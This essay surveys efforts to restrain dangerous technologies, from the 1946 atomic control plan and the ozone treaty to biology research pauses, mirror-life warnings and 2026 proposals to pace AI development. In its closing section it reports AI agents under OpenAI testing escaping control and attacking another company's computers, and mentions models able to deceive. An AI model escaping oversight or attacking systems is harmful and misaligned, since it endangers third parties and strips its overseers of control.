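In 1946 the American government proposed an institution that could have bound states in the way Bostrom has in mind. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants to study how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they began with little hope of recommending anything and ended in complete agreement.

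They rejected a plan in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A factory that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. They proposed instead that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving countries free to do safer work such as medical research. Any other uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no decisive lead and would give other countries plenty of warning.

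The plan called for the United States to hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and did not require it to stop making bombs at the outset. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that sharing the information needed at the start might shorten another country's five-year bomb program by up to a year.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (as quoted in Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied on openness and cooperation between the Americans and the Soviets, without immediate punishment. Baruch added swift penalties for violators that no country could veto.

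The Soviet Union answered within days that countries should ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before working out controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Each government wanted the other to be the first to take a step that would be hard to reverse. The American plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have had the Americans give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. The Soviets were in fact building them, and tested their first in 1949.

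Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure to have had more than enough causes. By mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had. But they also stress that powerful people took the idea seriously. The American government officially offered to give up its monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history, and some supporters of the offer normally thought about foreign policy in terms of national power.

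The moment was unusually favorable in several ways. The two countries had just been allies, everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and only one country had it. But the two countries had incompatible political systems and knew very little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against judging how likely such plans are to succeed from one episode, since a single large shock might have changed the outcome. The episode does show that agreeing about the danger is not enough if neither side trusts the order in which they are to disarm.

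### Limits that lasted for a while

Later negotiators had more modest aims. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and those that have them agree to pursue disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert material to weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

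In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but with far less success on disarmament. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, since some countries went without bombs because the United States had promised to defend them, and all were short of enriched uranium.

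The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, also limited their arsenals. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, attribute large cuts since the end of the Cold War to a series of treaties between the two countries. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts it at 12,187 in January 2026, more than 80 percent lower.

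Limiting an arsenal is easier than abolishing it, because a country gains more from hiding a few weapons as the limit approaches zero. If two countries may each have 1,550 nuclear warheads and one hides an extra 50, the other can still retaliate and has lost very little. But a country that hides 50 when both are supposed to have none is the only nuclear power in the world. Inspections therefore have to become more intrusive as the limit falls. The same reasoning applies to other weapons.

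New START, the last in the series of U.S.-Russian nuclear arms treaties, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump turned him down, and by December no negotiations had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

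Trump wants China in any new treaty. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. On November 19 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals. Trump said that morning that he had asked China to stop building, and that the Chinese had asked in return whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons, which he called "a hard thing". SIPRI expects the long decline in the number of warheads to reverse in the coming years. In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on a final document at a third consecutive review conference.

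### Why the ozone treaty worked

The best example of successful global governance is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but governments soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Production and use of the gases it controls have fallen by about 99 percent.

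In 2016 a team led by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon reported that the September ozone hole over Antarctica had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometers since 2000, and attributed over half of this to falling chlorine levels. According to a 2022 international assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In a NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, published in 2009, two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

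CFCs were an unusually easy Type 2b problem. A few large companies made most of them, and substitutes turned out to be fairly cheap. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would save the United States far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if other countries did nothing. The United States, the largest producer, therefore had no reason to wait for the rest. The treaty barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it gave poorer countries extra time and money to adapt.

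Cheating was also detectable. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and within a few years emissions had fallen again. A few years of cheating did little lasting damage because the ozone layer changes slowly.

The nuclear agreements that worked had some of the same advantages. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and each kept enough weapons that the other gained little from cheating. These advantages disappear in the scenarios that worry Bostrom most. A country that cheats on a ban might win a war outright, and a hidden laboratory might need to succeed only once. His remedy also requires an institution that can force a great power to comply, and neither the ozone treaty nor any nuclear treaty gave an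 institution that ability.

### When the remedy becomes the danger

An institution with that power could itself become a catastrophe. Bostrom lists some drawbacks of surveillance and world governance but says almost nothing more about them, and he warns readers not to conclude that he considers the objections weak. He mentions that despots could use the technology to prevent rebellion, and that people who are always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If the wrong people captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because nobody would be left outside it to try something better.

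Maxwell Tabarrok developed the objection in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). Leaving aside the value of liberty, he argued that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. Governments have carried out the worst mass killings in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's.

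Tabarrok expects a world government to make staying in power its priority, whatever its founders intended. It would crush dissent and discourage inventions that might create new centers of wealth and influence, which could cause permanent stagnation. It would also want the most dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons and AI, for itself so that it could stay ahead of any rebels.

He adds that governments don't always solve problems they have the power to solve. Many subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming although they could stop, because the beneficiaries lobby and most voters hardly notice the cost. A world government would face lobbying too. Tabarrok would rather rely on antidotes, such as better vaccines and protective equipment, which need no central authority.

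Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Tabarrok had misread Bostrom. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and presents it as one reason for stronger policing and governance, to be weighed against others. One reader pointed out that if vaccines could stop a pathogen, it would not devastate civilization by default, so Tabarrok's antidotes concern a different case from Bostrom's. Others said that surveillance could be temporary or limited to certain activities, and that countries can govern one technology together without a world government.

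Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording had been sloppy. But he noted that, according to the paper's own list of policy implications, a general defense against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also asked how anyone would take the powers back once the danger had passed.

The readers are right about what Bostrom claims, but Tabarrok's main point still holds because it concerns the same risks that the remedy is supposed to reduce. A standing surveillance system creates its own risk every year it exists. If the chance that someone uses it to seize permanent power is 0.2 percent a year, the chance is about 18 percent over a century and 86 percent over a thousand years. To be worth having, the system would have to prevent a larger risk than it creates, and nobody knows the size of either risk.

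Bostrom himself quotes a warning that a surveillance network, once built, would be hard to dismantle, and he calls a network that is built but left switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can use it. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in a panic. The worry about panic is reasonable, since the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But a government that already had the careful system might still expand it after an attack.

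The two writers hold fairly similar views on smaller steps. Tabarrok thinks modest international policing of the riskiest technologies could be worthwhile, and Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures of this kind. For example, governments could run background checks on people who work in certain laboratories and track dangerous materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Such measures don't intrude on most people's lives, but they stop working once the equipment becomes cheap and easy to build at home.

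## Holding back some technologies and hastening others

Governments would have less to police if nobody developed the most dangerous technologies. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed this in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired (2000). Under his proposal, which he called *relinquishment*, people would choose not to develop these technologies and would stop seeking some of the knowledge behind them. Tanny asks people to become choosier about knowledge in general, but Joy named three fields: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic self-copying machine could keep spreading after a single accident.

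Joy expected these technologies to be harder to control than the atomic bomb. Governments had built bombs in their own laboratories from rare materials, whereas companies would develop the new technologies for profit, and knowledge alone might be enough to do great harm. He also doubted that people could build defenses against them. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested building machines that would act as an immune system, protecting the living world from runaway machines. Joy replied that the protective machines might attack the living world too.

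Joy drew hope from the way governments had renounced biological weapons. The United States ended its program in 1969 without asking other countries for anything in return. He explained that such weapons took enormous effort to create, but terrorists and hostile countries could then copy them easily, so Americans were safer without them. In 1972 governments agreed on a worldwide ban, the Biological Weapons Convention.

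The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its plants and killed more than 60 people, but the Russian government did not admit to the program until 1992. The convention has no inspectors. Joy knew verification would be difficult, and wrote that it gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. He wanted scientists to take an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

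Bostrom agrees with Joy that people could sensibly give up particular dangerous lines of work. Joy had not asked for a halt to all invention, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe in itself. One of Bostrom's examples is using lasers to enrich uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind used in bombs, and factories now concentrate it with thousands of centrifuges. A laser tuned to affect only that kind might concentrate it in a smaller building with less electricity, which would make a secret bomb program cheaper and harder to find.

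In return, people would get slightly cheaper nuclear power. Enrichment makes up roughly 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so even halving its price would save only 2 or 3 percent. The case for giving up a technology is rarely this clear, yet American regulators licensed a commercial laser plant in 2012. The company never built it, but was still developing the method in 2025.

### Which inventions come first

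Bostrom's broader advice is *differential technological development*. He argues that people should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies.

Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive would matter even if, as some people believe, everything that can be invented eventually will be. Suppose a new weapon will be ready in 20 years and a defense against it in 30, and each year between the two carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster is then about 18 percent. If funders delay the weapon by three years and bring the defense forward by three, the gap shrinks from ten years to four and the chance falls to about 8 percent, though people end up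 with the same inventions. Slowing all research to half speed would double the gap to 20 years and raise the chance to about 33 percent, unless people used the extra time to prepare in other ways.

Bostrom admits that choosing which technologies to develop first is not a lasting solution when a defense is much harder to develop than the weapon, or when attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

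Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked out how governments and funders could apply the principle. They describe three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another one:

- *Safety technologies* make the risky technology itself less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor.
- *Defensive technologies* protect people without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
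- *Substitutes* provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal power station.

Their model is climate policy, in which governments subsidized solar and wind power while they were expensive, and their prices fell until they could compete with coal. An early version of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach can work even after a harmful technology has spread widely. A substitute also creates less political resistance than a ban, since nobody has to do without electricity.

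In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on the joint paper, Sandberg finds a forerunner of the idea of favoring defense in the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi. More than 2,000 years ago, they tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors, and taught threatened cities how to withstand sieges so that aggressive war would not be worthwhile.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a political program around defense. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technology, but to favor tools that protect more than they harm and that don't concentrate power. He argues that where attacking is easy, people end up either at war or ruled by whoever is strongest.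 Better defenses would therefore reduce the need for the kind of surveillance that Bostrom imagined.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how this might work. Sewage monitoring gives early warning, and pocket devices detect the virus in the air. Buildings filter their air, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60 percent of people follow simple advice on masks and staying home, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

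None of these defenses has to be perfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that number, it falls to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then take precautions that cut the infections they cause by three quarters, the average falls to about 0.8, and each round of infections is smaller than the last.

This answers part of Joy's objection to shields. He compared them to the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles, which at best would have let a few percent through. A few percent of several thousand warheads could still destroy dozens of cities, but a disease dies out even if many infections get past the defenses. A shield is therefore much more promising against germs that spread from person to person than against nuclear weapons, though it would work less well against a germ that also multiplies in soil or animals.

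Buterin took one criticism particularly seriously. People worried about AI told him that good defenses might take decades to build, while superintelligence could be only a few years away, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work. He proposed making people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. He would also extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability wasn't enough, he would support creating a way to shut down most industrial AI hardware for a year or two in an emergency. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters. Joy had already quoted an engineer's observation that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

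### Telling protection from danger

A funder who wants to speed up protective work first has to recognize it. Sandbrink and his colleagues say that speeding it up requires predicting what a technology will do and being able to change how soon it arrives, and they conclude that each is sometimes possible.

Some technologies are easy to classify as protective or dangerous. An air filter is almost useless as a weapon, and a more contagious virus has no everyday use. Missile defense is harder to classify. Interceptors protect cities, but a country that has them might strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy has left. The United States and the Soviet Union considered this dangerous enough that in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defenses, and the limits lasted 30 years.

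An experiment can also be both protective and dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said health officials could learn from the results which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Critics said that, to prepare for a pandemic, the teams had created a virus that might cause one. Both descriptions are accurate, so a funder has to compare the value of the warning with the chance that the virus escapes or that someone copies the experiment, rather than classify the work as protective or dangerous.

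Imperfect sorting still helps with ordinary risks. Suppose half of 100 projects are protective and half are dangerous, and a funder judges 70 percent of each correctly. It will then support 35 protective projects and 15 dangerous ones, much better than an even split. But if a single dangerous project could cause a catastrophe, 15 is far too many. Preventing such a catastrophe requires firmer limits on particular experiments, which biologists have tried several times.

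### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method of joining genes from different species. One of their fears was that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might spread cancer. Nobody inspected laboratories, but researchers seem to have complied.

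The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under rules requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines the next year. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the guidelines prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

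Local committees checked compliance, and laboratories that broke the rules risked losing their funding. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier that NIH had not yet approved, then destroyed the material and started again. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026) describes the decades of research since then as "without incident".

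The scientists who paused had a strong reason to agree on rules, because they wanted to use the method and feared that politicians might impose something worse. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers will wait for safety rules, but weaker evidence about whether they will give up a line of work for good.

Researchers who study dangerous viruses have found it harder to agree. In January 2012, after an outcry over the ferret experiments, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended to a year. In 2014 a series of accidents at American government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, renewed concern. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue.

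Officials relied largely on what researchers told them to expect. In 2016 they asked whether a project in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause, and accepted the grant holder's argument that it didn't. The pause ended in December 2017, after just over three years, when the government introduced a procedure for reviewing such experiments individually. Both ferret teams later received permission to resume.

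On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. The order gave them 120 days, but they took almost 15 months. The new policy replaces rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Officials now ask whether an experiment could produce any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, instead of listing particular germs.

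Agencies cannot fund gain-of-function experiments that could have serious consequences for society. For borderline cases, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) requires an independent body to confirm that the work falls outside the definition of such research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions with federal funding must now check all their life-science research, and that violators can lose funding for up to five years.

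The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because it rules out work like the ferret experiments and the re-creation of the 1918 flu virus. Experts who spoke to Infection Control Today for *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy also leaves a large gap for privately funded work. The research-training organization CITI Program points out that the policy restricts only federal money and that forbidding private work would take a new law.

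Limits on human reproduction have lasted longer. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. The bans have been fairly easy to keep because Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds to have a child who is a genetic copy of someone.

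Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, could prevent genetic disease. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the practice prohibited it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. He had used a forged ethics approval, and the world learned of the experiment only after the girls were born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

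This restraint continued after one violation, but money could still weaken it. In 2025 two American startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing.

### The warning against mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create *mirror bacteria*, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

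The scientists published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably not work against it either. A mirror bacterium could find less food, but if it were hardy enough it might infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit. The scientists thought anyone who wanted to make one was at least a decade from being able to.

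Several of them had been working toward mirror cells. Kate Adamala, who led the paper, was one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for such research. Two of the signatories recall in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that everyone involved had looked forward to seeing the field succeed. Their warning is more credible because they were giving up their own projects.

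Funders and governments responded over the next two years. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only listed mirror biology among the topics open to misuse.

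In March 2026 the scientific advisers of the United Nations secretary-general called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high". In July the American government included these organisms in its ban on funding dangerous research. The same month RAND, an American research institute, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which advises policymakers to start on laws and treaties early because they take so long, and to treat medical defenses as a limited fallback.

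The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written after a meeting in Singapore in September 2026, notes that no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror life exists. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Drug makers use mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. But the methods for making larger mirror molecules would also help someone build a mirror cell. If governments restrict research at an early stage, patients may lose useful drugs, but a later limit could let someone get within a few steps of making a mirror bacterium without breaking any rule.

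Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on basic research. Some of the harms predicted from mirror organisms cannot be confirmed without making one.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* observes that the pause on mirror life has held so far. But nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the two years it has lasted, so this is weak evidence that the pause would hold once somebody could. The warning has probably achieved more by changing what scientists choose to work on, since there may be no violators to catch for many years.

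### Temptations that people resisted

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing technologies. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and the genetic modification of humans. Countries barely pursue human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive and they have no formal agreement to abstain. She adds that the profit motive is often weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

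Grace also points out that coordination doesn't always require a treaty. The whole world avoids eating sand, for example, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Mirror bacteria may be a similar case. Unlike nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage, they seem to offer no substantial benefit to anyone (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Her group then studied harder cases, in which somebody had much to gain. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for people or organizations that could have expected to profit from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases. The table shows what people gave up, as estimated in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

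| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | Large countries and international organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid pandemic |

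These sums show that people can turn down enormous benefits. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that it is often unclear who would have received the money, which is a major weakness in the evidence. A drug company gains little of the value when its vaccine arrives a month early, so it may not have been very tempted.

The objection is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet would cost $1–10 billion a year. A country that received 5 percent of the benefit would gain at least $50 billion, so it could profit even if it paid the whole cost.

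Scientists held back geoengineering mainly by treating the subject as taboo, and environmental groups helped by opposing even small experiments. The taboo gave a few respected people great influence. When the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than 20-fold within two years. A restraint that depends on professional disapproval can disappear quickly once a few insiders change their minds.

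Holding back a technology also makes further restraint more likely. Countries that stopped building nuclear power stations stopped learning how to build them cheaply, which made the next one harder to justify. Regulators have reason to be cautious too, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for rejecting something that would have saved lives.

People do not always hold back the right technologies. According to Grace, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against one kind of streptococcus for about 30 years, although the bacterium killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries that rejected nuclear power burned coal, which is far more deadly. People sometimes restrict whatever caused a memorable accident or scandal, and they may neglect dangers that have never harmed anyone.

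### When more people want the technology

The restraints that lasted mostly had three advantages: few people could do the work, they had little to gain from it, and experts could describe the danger clearly. Mint gives a stricter list of five conditions for the pause on mirror life: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, its leaders were willing to stop, it was small, it had attracted no commercial money, and it mattered to no rivalry between governments. Mint suggests that the pause might have failed if any of these conditions had been missing, but a single case can't show that all five are necessary. Recombinant DNA had enormous commercial promise, yet its pause held as long as its organizers intended.

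The number of people able to do the work matters most when a single violation could be disastrous. As with the unilateralist's curse, each additional laboratory that could make a forbidden organism raises the chance that one of them will. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment wronged three children and their families, but the ban on such work took hold again afterward. If a mirror bacterium escaped, it might be too late for enforcement to help.

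The Soviet weapons program shows that the three advantages are not always enough to hold back a technology. Only a few governments could have built such a program, none could sell its products, and everyone understood that plague and anthrax were dangerous. But Soviet leaders wanted a military advantage, and nobody could inspect their laboratories. Buterin similarly expects AI safety rules to exempt the armed forces by default, although he thinks they are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

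Governments can create some of these advantages where they are missing. They can require a license for dangerous equipment so that fewer people have it, make companies pay for the harm they cause so that recklessness is less profitable, and fund experiments that show a danger before it kills anyone. They are also more likely to hold back a technology if they start before it exists. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Countries that flout international rules usually lack the wealth and legal stability that attract inventors, but they can copy what others have made.

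AI has few of the features that helped the biologists. Companies earn large sums from it, governments see it as a source of power, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. AI Impacts adds that an unlicensed nuclear power station is obvious early in its construction, while a data center training a dangerous model may look just like one running a search engine. The biologists could mostly rely on trust because few of them wanted to break the rules. Developers of a profitable technology have much stronger reasons to cheat, so restraining them would require inspections of the kind the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks.

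## The proposals of 2026 to pace AI development

In 2026, employees and heads of the leading AI companies, some of the people with the most to gain from AI, proposed *pacing* its development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast a technology advances so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

Others had already asked for more drastic limits. In March 2023 hundreds of AI experts and businesspeople signed an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reports that they feared an "out-of-control race" and wanted time to study the risks. No leading company agreed to stop, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, called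 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories. Neither document set out a way to check that companies had stopped.

### An open letter asking for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026, makes a more modest request. It asks the American government to back "an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories warn that once AI automates AI research, development might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. Mowshowitz reprints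 the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The letter doesn't propose slowing down now. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that people needed a plan for how to do it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of whom withheld their names. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's had signed by the first evening. He noticed that Musk's xAI was missing.

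Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too mild. It says that a good future with AI "is not guaranteed", even though some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at a few percent and others at over 90%. If engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that vaguer wording let more people sign. That is probably true, but the vague wording also lets a government satisfy the letter by funding some research.

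Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies turned to the government because their leaders increasingly agreed that they might have to slow down, but none could risk doing it alone. According to Fortune (2026), the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But stopping individual products is much easier than slowing the research behind all of them.

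### Amodei's two essays

In January Amodei called the AI race a trap and saw little hope of restraint. By September he was asking for restraint, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons he changed his mind.

One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Amodei thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and METR's later study of Anthropic found a similar acceleration. The other reason is an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another company's computers. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026)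 objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it making models safe.

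He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
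3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

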